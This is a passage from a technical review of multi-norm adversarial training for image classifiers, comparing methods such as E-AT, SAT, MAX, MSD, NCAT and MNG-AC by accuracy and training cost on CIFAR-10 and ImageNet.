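Single-step training can produce a network that isn't robust but whose gradients mislead attacks. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, help expose this. One defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 41.4% accuracy under L1-APGD, which uses gradients, but only 20.2% under Square Attack, so its gradients were misleading.

NCAT shows the opposite pattern. Sriramanan and colleagues report that the ResNet-18 kept 60.1% accuracy under Square Attack in L1 and 53.8% in L-infinity, compared with 46.9% and 46.0% under the full AutoAttack suite. Gradient attacks are therefore stronger than Square Attack, as they should be. Accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the radius increased in each norm. Sriramanan and colleagues also built an L1 attack around NCAT's own nuclear-norm objective, but it was much weaker than AutoAttack and left accuracy at 75.3%.

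These checks make hidden gradients unlikely on CIFAR-10, but they don't rule out a collapse on other datasets. In Pan and Yao's tests, NuAT nearly matched multi-step training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 (50.1% against 50.5%), but fell far behind on CIFAR-100 (14.4% against 26.9%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.2% against 19.8%). The curriculum might prevent this, as it does for L1, but Sriramanan and colleagues didn't test NCAT on either dataset.

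### Single-step training in 2026

Against a single threat model, the best single-step methods now nearly match multi-step training. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings. LIET, the strongest on Tiny-ImageNet, reached 19.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while multi-step training reached 19.8% and took 2.5 times as long. On CIFAR-10, LIET was half a point behind multi-step training. Some fast methods are still unreliable. For example, ELLE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs.

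Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to work on different datasets without retuning. The trainer compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image, which the weight update yields almost for free. If the loss is nearly linear, the two agree. Their agreement, averaged over recent batches, is v, and it sets the largest step for the next batch:

    largest step  =  min( 2 × eps_inf,  0.02 / (1 − v) )

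At eps_inf = 8/255, the maximum step starts to shrink when v drops below about 0.68. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and this maximum, so the network can't overfit to one step size. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, a widely used method that relies on extra random noise, kept 1.9%.

Almost all of this progress concerns one norm at a time. Pan and Yao report no results for several norms together, and SORA's main experiments use only L-infinity. Mehouachi and Jabari adjust the training norm between L2 and L-infinity and test on both, but leave out L1. Jiang, Liu and colleagues' single-step method, Fast-EG-l1, covers only L1. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies the L0 norm, which counts how many values change, and finds that single-step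 training collapses with it too.

Of these methods, only NCAT trains against L1 and L-infinity together. A natural next experiment would alternate Fast-EG-l1 with a recent L-infinity method such as SORA and compare the result with E-AT, using the same weight averaging and number of epochs for both.

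## Briefly fine-tuning a model that is robust in one norm

SAT, E-AT and NCAT all reduce the computation per batch. Fine-tuning instead reduces the number of batches, because it briefly continues the training of an existing network. Croce and Hein found that a network already robust in one norm needs only one to three epochs of E-AT to become robust on the union of all three norms. Many such networks are free to download from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and some are larger than most people could afford to train.

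Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for three epochs took eight minutes and raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Training the same network from scratch with E-AT takes 80 epochs and reaches 42.4%. But the saving nearly disappears for anyone who has to train the starting network first.

### The recipe

Fine-tuning uses E-AT unchanged, including its error-weighted random choice between L1 and L-infinity. The other settings depend on the dataset.

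| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better | 0.01 (0.0005 for XCiT-S) |
| Learning rate falls tenfold | after each epoch | after each third of the epoch |
| APGD steps for L-infinity | 10 | 5 |
| APGD steps for L1 | 10 | 15 |

On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate worked better for the smaller networks. Croce and Hein also start training ResNet-18 from scratch at this rate, so the first epoch of fine-tuning can change the weights a lot, and the other two make smaller corrections.

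Some of the starting networks had been trained on more images than the standard 50,000. For these, half of each fine-tuning batch came from a set of 500,000 extra images. An epoch still ended after one pass through the standard images, so three epochs used at most 150,000 of the extra ones.

### Comparing methods on the same starting network

Methods other than E-AT also work for fine-tuning. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each of five methods. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the second-to-last column repeats the union accuracies from 80 epochs of training from scratch.

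| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Union from scratch | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – | – |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 ± 0.3 | 40.4 | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 ± 0.4 | 40.1 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 | 43.9 | 306 |
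| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 | 42.4 | 160 |

With brief fine-tuning, E-AT matches MAX in about a third of the time, whereas it trails MAX by 1.6 points when both are trained from scratch. The gap closes because MAX does worse with brief fine-tuning, not because E-AT does better. MAX and MSD finish 1.8 and 1.3 points below their from-scratch results, while the other three methods finish within 0.6 points of theirs.

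E-AT loses so little because it had more L1 robustness than it needed. Its L1 accuracy is 4.3 points lower than with training from scratch, but its L-infinity accuracy, which limits union accuracy, is 1.3 points higher.

Whether E-AT ties with MAX depends on the starting network. When Croce and Hein started from an L1-robust ResNet-18, MAX reached 41.5% union accuracy and E-AT reached 40.3%. From an L2-robust one, MAX reached 40.0% and E-AT 39.4%. Fine-tuning with Jiang and Singh's RAMP also gives higher union accuracy than fine-tuning with E-AT.

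On ImageNet, Croce and Hein compared only SAT and E-AT, because the other methods take too much computation. Starting from an L-infinity-robust ResNet-50, E-AT reached 21.7% and SAT 19.4%. Starting from an L2-robust one, they reached 23.1% and 21.1%. Models on ImageNet are least robust to L1, which SAT uses in only a third of the batches and E-AT in about half or more. This probably explains much of the difference.

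### Large networks

Fine-tuning is most useful for networks that would take too long to train on the union from scratch. The table gives accuracies before and after three epochs of E-AT on CIFAR-10, measured on 1,000 test images. All five networks had been trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 88.7 → 86.2 | 50.9 → 46.0 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
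| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 87.2 → 88.3 | 56.6 → 49.3 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (a) | yes | 90.3 → 90.3 | 59.1 → 52.6 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (b) | yes | 89.9 → 91.2 | 62.9 → 53.9 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 90.7 → 91.6 | 65.6 → 54.3 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |

WideResNet-70-16's union accuracy of 51.2% was the highest reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. The network's L2 accuracy also rose, from 66.9% to 78.2%, although E-AT uses no L2 attacks. A network of the same design trained specifically on L2 reached 81.7%.

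However, fine-tuning lowered L-infinity accuracy by 11.3 points. Networks that started with more L-infinity robustness generally lost more of it. The networks' L-infinity accuracies were 14.7 points apart before fine-tuning and 8.3 points apart afterwards.

Croce and Hein point out that many of these networks beat the WideResNet-28-10s they trained from scratch, the best of which reached 47.4% with MAX. But every network that scored higher than that used extra images, and the ones trained from scratch did not. Without them, even the much larger WideResNet-34-20 reached only 46.2%. The results show that fine-tuning quickly gives large networks good union accuracy, but not that it beats training the same network from scratch on the same images.

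On ImageNet, one epoch was enough to produce what Croce and Hein believe were the first networks with reported robustness in several norms.

| Network | Original training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a) | L-infinity | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 (b) | L-infinity | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
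| ResNet-50 (c) | L2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |
| DeiT-S | L-infinity | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | L-infinity | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

XCiT-S did best on the union and kept the highest clean accuracy. Unlike on CIFAR-10, every network lost clean accuracy, by 2.0 to 8.1 points.

### Choosing a starting network

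On CIFAR-10, it would be a mistake to pick the RobustBench network with the highest union accuracy. The table compares ResNet-18s after three epochs of E-AT. The last row comes from a single run, and the others are averages over five runs.

| Original training | Union before | Clean accuracy after | L-infinity after | L1 after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7.7 | 82.7 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
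| L1 | 22.0 | 83.6 | 40.5 | 55.3 | 40.3 |
| L2 | 23.1 | 85.8 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 38.5 | 29.8 |

The L-infinity network has the lowest union accuracy of the three robust networks before fine-tuning and the highest afterwards. L1 robustness is quick to learn, rising by 41 points in three epochs. L-infinity robustness takes longer to learn, and the networks that started with little of it reached only about 40%. Starting with robustness in the norm that will be weakest at the end is better, and on CIFAR-10 that norm is L-infinity.

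Fine-tuning also works on a model trained to be robust to perturbations outside the Lp norms. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained on perturbed images similar to the originals under LPIPS, a measure that approximates human judgement. Its union accuracy rose from 27.7% to 42.3%. ResNet-50s first trained for L-infinity and L2 robustness reached 43.4% and 41.7% after fine-tuning. With one run each and 1,000 test images, these differences are too small to rank the three models.

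An ordinary network is a poor starting point for such a short run. After three epochs, its clean accuracy had dropped from 94.4% to 66.6%, and its union accuracy was only 29.8%.

On ImageNet, the L2-robust ResNet-50 reached 23.1% after fine-tuning, compared with 22.6% and 21.7% for the two L-infinity-robust ones. Croce and Hein attribute its lead to its initial L1 accuracy of 14.0%, since both L-infinity networks started at zero in L1, the norm in which the ImageNet models are least robust. The L2 network was also originally trained with an L2 radius of 3, larger than the 2 used in the test, so it had little L2 robustness to lose, and its accuracy rose in all three norms.

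The advantage is small, though. The better L-infinity ResNet-50 is only half a point behind on the union and has 3.4 points more clean accuracy. The same reasoning would favour starting from an L1-robust model on ImageNet, but Croce and Hein knew of no earlier ImageNet networks with reported L1 robustness and did not test one. On MNIST, where L2 is E-AT's weakest norm, they got their best results by starting from an L2-robust model.

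### How many epochs are enough

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the ResNet-18 for longer, using one run for each setting.

| Epochs of E-AT | L-infinity start: clean | L-infinity start: L1 | L-infinity start: union | Ordinary start: clean | Ordinary start: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.3 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 72.1 | 35.6 |
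| 10 | 84.0 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 75.4 | 36.9 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 52.1 | 43.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 |

The three-epoch run from the L-infinity start happened to score below the five-run average of 42.2%, so going from 3 to 15 epochs probably adds about one point of union accuracy rather than two. Clean accuracy improves more clearly and ends higher than before fine-tuning.

Croce and Hein describe the 15-epoch result as similar to that of MAX trained from scratch, for which they quote 43.3%. Their table of from-scratch results lists 44.0% for MAX, about 0.8 points above the 15-epoch result.

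Fine-tuning from an ordinary network improves much more with longer training, gaining about ten points of union accuracy between 3 and 15 epochs. At 15 epochs, its union accuracy is 2.4 points below that of E-AT from scratch, after less than a fifth as many epochs of adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is still about six points lower. This may be acceptable for someone who has an ordinary network, no robust one and little computing time.

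On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning can be enough with the right starting model. An L-infinity-robust ResNet-50 reached 42.8% after one epoch and 43.4% after three. The L2-robust ResNet-50 gained more from the extra epochs, rising from 39.7% to 41.7%, and an L1-robust ResNet-18 rose from 37.6% to 40.1%. On ImageNet, training the L2-robust ResNet-50 for three epochs instead of one raised its union accuracy by 0.6 points and added 27 hours of training.

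Fine-tuning may need to run longer when there are more attacks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks with their CAS method and found that accuracy on SVHN was unstable for about the first six epochs and improved little after the tenth. They kept the learning rate fixed at 0.1, twice Croce and Hein's highest starting value, which may explain some of the instability.

### The full cost for a ResNet-18

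Fine-tuning can save a lot of time or almost none, depending on who trains the starting network. By Croce and Hein's timings, L-infinity training from scratch takes 80 × 151 = 12,080 seconds. Three epochs of E-AT add 3 × 160 = 480 seconds, bringing the total to 12,560 seconds. MAX from scratch takes 80 × 466 = 37,280 seconds.

| Route | Seconds | Time | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network, 3 epochs of E-AT | 480 | 8 minutes | 42.2 |
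| Existing network, 3 epochs of MSD | 918 | 15 minutes | 42.6 |
| Existing network, 15 epochs of E-AT | 2,400 | 40 minutes | 43.2 (one run) |
| L-infinity training, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 12,560 | 3.5 hours | 42.2 |
| L-infinity training, then 15 epochs of E-AT | 14,480 | 4.0 hours | 43.2 (one run) |
| E-AT from scratch | 12,800 | 3.6 hours | 42.4 |
| MSD from scratch | 24,480 | 6.8 hours | 43.9 |
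| MAX from scratch | 37,280 | 10.4 hours | 44.0 |

If the robust network already exists, fine-tuning it with E-AT for three epochs takes about 1/78 as long as training from scratch with MAX, and 1/27 as long as training from scratch with E-AT. Trying both learning rates only doubles the time, from eight minutes to sixteen.

If the network has to be trained first, training and fine-tuning together take about a third as long as MAX. Training from scratch with E-AT differs from this by four minutes and 0.2 points of union accuracy, so almost all of the time saved over MAX comes from running one attack per batch.

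Training a single-norm network first can still make sense for a developer who wants several versions of it. One L-infinity network can be fine-tuned into a union-robust version, an L1 version and an L2 version, each in only a few more minutes. The developer can also change the radii later without training from scratch.

Fine-tuning saves more time on larger networks. An epoch for WideResNet-70-16 took Croce and Hein about 6,100 seconds with the standard images and more than 10,000 with the extra ones, so three epochs with the extra images took a little over eight hours. At that rate, 30 epochs of E-AT, as in their from-scratch runs for WideResNet-28-10, would take more than 80 hours. If MAX took 2.7 times as long per epoch, as it did on WideResNet-28-10, 30 epochs would take over nine days. On ImageNet, the whole fine-tuning run took 13.5 hours, less than half the estimated time for a single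 epoch of MAX.

### Converting a network from one norm to another

Some users want robustness in a single norm other than the one their network was trained on. For this case, Croce and Hein fine-tuned networks on attacks in the new norm only, again for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

| Network | Original norm | New norm | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
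| WideResNet-70-16 | L-infinity | – | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | | L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | | L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2 | – | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | | L-infinity | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | | L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18 | L1 | – | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| | | L-infinity | 82.7 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | | L2 | 88.0 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |
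| XCiT-S (ImageNet) | L-infinity | – | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| | | L1 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |

The largest change was in the L1 accuracy of the L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16, which rose from 8.1% to 70.2%. The previous best was 60.3%, though that came from a ResNet-18 trained without extra images. The L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 started with a much higher L1 accuracy, 34.6%, but ended slightly lower, at 68.9%.

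Conversion to L-infinity is less complete. The L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 reached 58.5%, seven points below the network trained on L-infinity from the start, and the ResNet-18 reached 44.2%, about four points below its L-infinity-trained counterpart. Conversion to L2 works well. The ResNet-18 reached 69.8%, slightly above the 68.7% that Croce and Hein got by training on L2 from scratch.

Fine-tuning reduces accuracy in the original norm most when it moves a network between L1 and L-infinity. L-infinity accuracy fell by 31.7 points when the first WideResNet-70-16 was fine-tuned for L1, and L1 accuracy fell by 34.9 points when the ResNet-18 was fine-tuned for L-infinity. L2 accuracy fell by only six to eight points when the second WideResNet-70-16 was fine-tuned for either L1 or L-infinity.

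E-AT avoids much of this loss because it still uses the old norm in some batches. The first WideResNet-70-16 kept 54.3% accuracy under L-infinity attacks after fine-tuning with E-AT, 20 points more than after training on L1 alone, but its L1 accuracy was 12 points lower. Its union accuracy was 51.2%, while the L1-only version's can't exceed 33.9%.

### Why fine-tuning on a new attack erases old robustness

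Losing an earlier skill while learning a new one is common in neural networks, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues analysed it for a network that has trained on an old attack and then trains on a new one. They approximated the change in the average of the two losses as

    change  ≲  − G × D × cos ψ  +  ½ × C × D²

Here D is the distance that the weights move, G is the length of the average loss's gradient, and C is its largest curvature. The angle ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the new attack. When ψ is below 90 degrees, the average loss is sure to fall, within this approximation, as long as

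    D  <  2 × G × cos ψ / C

If training on the old attack has converged, the gradient of the loss on that attack is close to zero. The two gradients in the formula then point the same way, and a small update for the new attack lowers the average loss. Updates do damage later, when the weights have moved far enough for the curvature term to dominate. This fits Croce and Hein's choice of a learning rate that falls quickly. However, the formula assumes small steps and a smooth loss, so a trainer can't use it to determine how many epochs are safe.

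Forgetting also depends on the pair of attacks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on an Lp attack improved robustness to most attacks outside the Lp norms, but fine-tuning on most of those attacks reduced Lp robustness. When they cycled through all 21 attacks in a fixed order on SVHN, weighted mean accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 55.9% when SAT drew the attacks at random.

### Regularized continual robust training

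In E-AT, the trainer knows all the norms in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who learns of new attacks after the network is in use and wants to update it quickly while keeping its robustness to the old attacks.

Their method combines two measures against forgetting. The first is replay, which means that fine-tuning continues to use the old attacks alongside the new one. They choose one attack per batch with E-AT's sampling rule, extended to any list of attacks. The other is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores:

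    total loss  =  adversarial loss  +  λ × average of  max over allowed x' of ‖ h(x') − h(x) ‖_2

Here x is the original image, x' is a perturbed version that the batch's attack allows, h gives the list of class scores, and λ is usually 0.5. Unlike NCAT's penalty, this one measures each image separately. Dai and colleagues estimate the maximum with a single attack step to save time.

They justify the penalty with a bound. Let r_1 and r_2 be the average of the largest distances that attacks 1 and 2 can move the scores. Then, with high probability,

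    loss under attack 1  −  loss under attack 2   ≤   M × (r_1 + r_2)  +  sampling error

where M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses stay close to the loss on clean images, so they can't be far from each other. The same bound holds for the gap between the union loss and the clean loss. The penalty on any one batch covers only that batch's attack, however, so it reduces the other attack's distance only indirectly.

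Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. They first trained the network on L2 attacks, then introduced three new attacks in turn, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each: StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, then L-infinity, then ReColor, which changes an image's colours. The table gives union accuracy over all the attacks known at each stage.

| Fine-tuning | After StAdv | After L-infinity | After ReColor | Hours for the three updates |
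|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
| Replay | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| Replay, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| MAX on all known attacks | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

During the StAdv update, L2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without replay or the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with the penalty. The difference was larger in the next update, when StAdv accuracy fell by 43 points without the penalty and by 14 with it. But by the fourth attack, union accuracy with the penalty alone was 19.2%, so replay was still needed. Together, replay and the penalty came within about a point of MAX and took roughly half as long to update.

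Part of the benefit comes from the starting network, because the penalty was also part of the initial L2 training for the networks in the penalty rows. When Dai and colleagues added the penalty only during fine-tuning, using pairs of attacks on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), union accuracy usually rose, by up to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the first attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was L-infinity. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise helped in initial training but often reduced union accuracy in fine-tuning.

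When training starts with L-infinity, replay appears to matter more than the penalty. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv alone reduced L-infinity accuracy from 51.4% to 31.1%. L-infinity accuracy was 35.7% when the network was trained and fine-tuned with the penalty, 44.8% with replay but no penalty, and 46.4% with both. After all four attacks, union accuracy was 37.2% with replay, 38.2% with replay and the penalty, and 41.5% with MAX fine-tuning.

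The update times leave out the initial training. In the sequence that starts with L2, initial training and three updates with replay and the penalty took 26.9 hours in total. Training from scratch on all four attacks, with one drawn at random per batch, took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%, about four points less than the fine-tuned model. MAX from scratch reached 37.4% in 61.1 hours. Fine-tuning saves time over a random draw only when attacks arrive one by one. Each update then takes around three hours, and Dai and colleagues put the speed-up over retraining at more than three times per new attack.

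The gains also depend on the dataset. On ImageNette, the penalty raised the final union accuracy with replay from 36.3% to 42.6%, but training with MAX from scratch reached 55.3%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally brought no improvement.

None of these experiments includes L1 attacks, so they don't show whether the penalty would help E-AT fine-tuning for the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity. E-AT already replays both extreme norms, and the penalty made each replay update 26% to 45% slower. A fair test would give E-AT without the penalty the same extra time, for example four epochs instead of three.

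## Learning a noise distribution

Adding random noise to an image takes far less computation than attacking it. Two methods from 2021 therefore use noise, adjusted during training, to provide some of the robustness that other methods get from attacks. MNG-AC adds noise to SAT, which attacks each batch in one randomly chosen norm. SNAP adds noise to L-infinity training, so the network's weights never train on L1 or L2 attacks.

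MNG-AC and SNAP both improve union accuracy over the training they build on. But most of MNG-AC's gain on CIFAR-10 comes from a loss term that doesn't need learned noise, and SAT outperformed it in a later comparison. SNAP's gains are larger, but its developers measured them with an older L1 attack.

### How MNG-AC works

MNG-AC (meta noise generator with adversarial consistency), by Madaan and colleagues, trains a classifier with weights θ alongside a small noise generator, g, with weights φ. The generator has four convolutional layers and takes as input an image x and a list z of random Gaussian numbers, so the noise depends on the image and varies between draws.

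For each batch, the trainer:

1. draws a norm at random and attacks the images in it, as in SAT, which gives x_adv;
2. adds the generator's noise to the clean images and projects the result into the ball of the same norm:

        x_aug  =  Proj( x + g_φ(z, x) )

3. takes a trial training step on the noisy images, with learning rate α:

        θ_trial  =  θ − α × ∇_θ L( f_θ(x_aug), y )

4. updates the generator to lower the trial classifier's loss on the attacked images:

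        new φ  =  φ − α × ∇_φ L( f_θ_trial(x_adv), y )

5. discards the trial weights, makes new noisy images with the updated generator, and updates θ to lower

        L( f_θ(x_adv), y )  +  β × JS( p_clean, p_adv, p_aug )

The generator can affect the loss in step 4 only through θ_trial, which depends on the noisy images. If G_aug and G_adv are the gradients of the classifier's loss on the noisy and attacked images, then for a small α

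    loss on x_adv after the trial step  ≈  loss before it  −  α × (G_aug · G_adv)

The generator therefore learns noise that changes the classifier's weights in a direction that also helps against the attack, even if the noise does not look like an attack.

JS in step 5 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the classifier's predicted probabilities differ between the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. With M as the average of the three sets of probabilities,

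    JS  =  ( KL(p_clean ‖ M)  +  KL(p_adv ‖ M)  +  KL(p_aug ‖ M) ) / 3

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are equal.

Madaan and colleagues set β to 12, which gives this consistency loss a lot of weight. Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.3 on the attacked one and 0.6 on the noisy one. The divergence is 0.137, and multiplying it by β gives a consistency loss of 1.64, more than the classification loss of 1.20. Raising β improved union accuracy by about five points on every dataset they tried, but lowered clean accuracy by about three.

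### What each part costs

Madaan and colleagues use 20 attack steps for L1 and 10 for the other norms, so an average SAT batch takes about 14 pairs of forward and backward passes. MNG-AC's consistency loss adds two pairs, one for the clean images and one for the noisy ones. Training the generator adds another pair for the trial step, plus a gradient through that step, which requires second derivatives and takes longer than an ordinary backward pass. Running the generator takes little time because it is small.

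On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss added 1.3 hours to SAT's 5.5, and the generator added another 1.6. The total of 8.4 hours is about half the time MAX and MSD took.

| Training | CIFAR-10 union | Hours | SVHN union | Hours | Tiny-ImageNet union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 25.6 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 29.4 | 4.3 |
| MAX | 39.7 | 16.3 | 28.8 | 22.7 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| MSD | 42.7 | 16.7 | 34.1 | 23.7 | 29.4 | 25.2 |
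| MNG-AC | 41.4 | 8.4 | 34.2 | 11.9 | 28.1 | 13.2 |

On CIFAR-10, MNG-AC beats MAX by 1.7 points and trails MSD by 1.3. Its best result is on SVHN, where it matches MSD's union accuracy and has a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with MSD's 81.8%.

The Tiny-ImageNet results are weak evidence about multi-norm training. At the radii used there (eps_1 = 7.8, eps_2 = 0.31 and eps_inf = 4/255), L-infinity training alone reaches 29.4% in a third of MNG-AC's time. Even that network is least accurate against L-infinity attacks, so training on L1 and L2 as well can barely raise union accuracy.

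As with SAT, adding another kind of attack does not have to make training longer. When Madaan and colleagues included a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, CIFAR-10 accuracy under that attack rose from 52.4% to 68.9%, and training took 6.0 hours. They also trained with extra unlabelled images, which raised union accuracy to 47.2% but took 78.5 hours.

### How much the generator contributes

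Madaan and colleagues tested the method's parts by adding them one at a time. In the middle row of the table, the noisy images contain plain Gaussian noise instead of the generator's noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union | SVHN union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 86.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 26.2 ± 0.8 |
| SAT with consistency loss | 80.3 | 40.6 | 62.0 | 40.6 ± 0.1 | 31.1 ± 1.4 |
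| MNG-AC | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 ± 0.7 | 34.2 ± 1.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss accounts for 5.6 of the 6.4 points gained on the union. The generator adds 0.8 points, about as much as the variation between runs, and increases training time more than the consistency loss does. It helps more on L1, where accuracy rises by 3.4 points, and it recovers 1.4 points of clean accuracy. The L1 gain doesn't help the union because accuracy is lowest on L-infinity.

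On SVHN, the generator adds 3.1 points and the consistency loss adds 4.9. The generator's gain is more than twice the variation between runs, so learned noise does seem to help on some datasets.

The ablation leaves out two useful comparisons. Applying a consistency loss to only the clean and attacked images would show whether the Gaussian noise contributes anything. Adding the same loss to MAX and MSD would show whether MNG-AC can still compete when all three methods use it.

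### The 2022 comparison

Croce and Hein retrained MNG-AC with its original code but raised the L1 radius from about 7.8 to 12. They compared it with their own versions of the other methods on the same network, WideResNet-28-10.

| Training | L-infinity, 2021 | Union, 2021 | L-infinity, 2022 | Union, 2022 | Seconds per epoch, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 35.1 | 35.0 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 925 |
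| E-AT | – | – | 46.6 | 46.4 | 921 |
| AVG | 34.1 | 34.1 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 2,771 |
| MSD | 43.5 | 42.7 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 1,554 |
| MAX | 39.9 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 2,479 |
| MNG-AC | 41.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 1,500 |

MNG-AC went from 6.4 points ahead of SAT to 2.4 points behind it, while taking 62% longer per epoch. It also lost nearly all of its speed advantage over MSD, which took only 4% longer in Croce and Hein's ten-step version.

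Several things changed between the two tests, but most of them are unlikely to explain the reversal:

- **L1 radius.** MNG-AC's union accuracy is within 0.2 points of its L-infinity accuracy in both tests, so failures under L1 attacks hardly affect it. A larger L1 radius could still affect training, but would probably make L-infinity robustness harder to learn, and L-infinity accuracy rose for every method.
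- **Attacks used in the evaluation.** The L1 attacks changed a lot, from SLIDE and other older attacks to APGD. For L-infinity, AutoAttack already set the result in 2021, and the 2022 test used its two versions of APGD.
- **Schedule.** Both groups trained for 30 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. The peak was 0.21 in the original MNG-AC setup and 0.1 for Croce and Hein's own networks.

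The training loss is a better explanation. Croce and Hein used TRADES for all the WideResNet-28-10s except MNG-AC. TRADES trains on the labels of clean images and penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. That penalty is a consistency loss. The four methods that gained it improved by 4.5 to 11.3 points under L-infinity attacks, while MNG-AC, which already had a consistency loss, improved by 2.1.

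Madaan and colleagues' own baselines support this. When they replaced standard L-infinity training with TRADES, L-infinity accuracy rose from 44.9% to 48.9% and union accuracy from 25.6% to 31.5%. Croce and Hein also trained SAT and E-AT with APGD, which may explain some of those methods' lead. Testing whether learned noise still helps would require adding the generator to SAT with the TRADES loss, which neither group did.

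### The dispute over L1 accuracy

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein had already tested a released MNG-AC network under L1 attacks. At radius 12, its accuracy was 51.9% under their L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with a reported 55.0%. Its accuracy under SLIDE was 55.1%, so the difference seems to come from the stronger attacks. The network lost 3.1 points, less than the released MSD and AVG networks, which lost 6.5 and 7.2.

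Their L1-trained network kept 60.3% accuracy under the same attacks. Madaan and colleagues called that comparison unfair because MNG-AC has to trade some L1 robustness for robustness in the other norms. Their objection is reasonable, since L1 training leaves a network weak against L-infinity attacks. But it doesn't explain the drop from 55.0% to 51.9%, which concerns a single network under different attacks. It also doesn't apply to the 2022 comparison with SAT and E-AT, which also aim for robustness on the union.

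### How SNAP works

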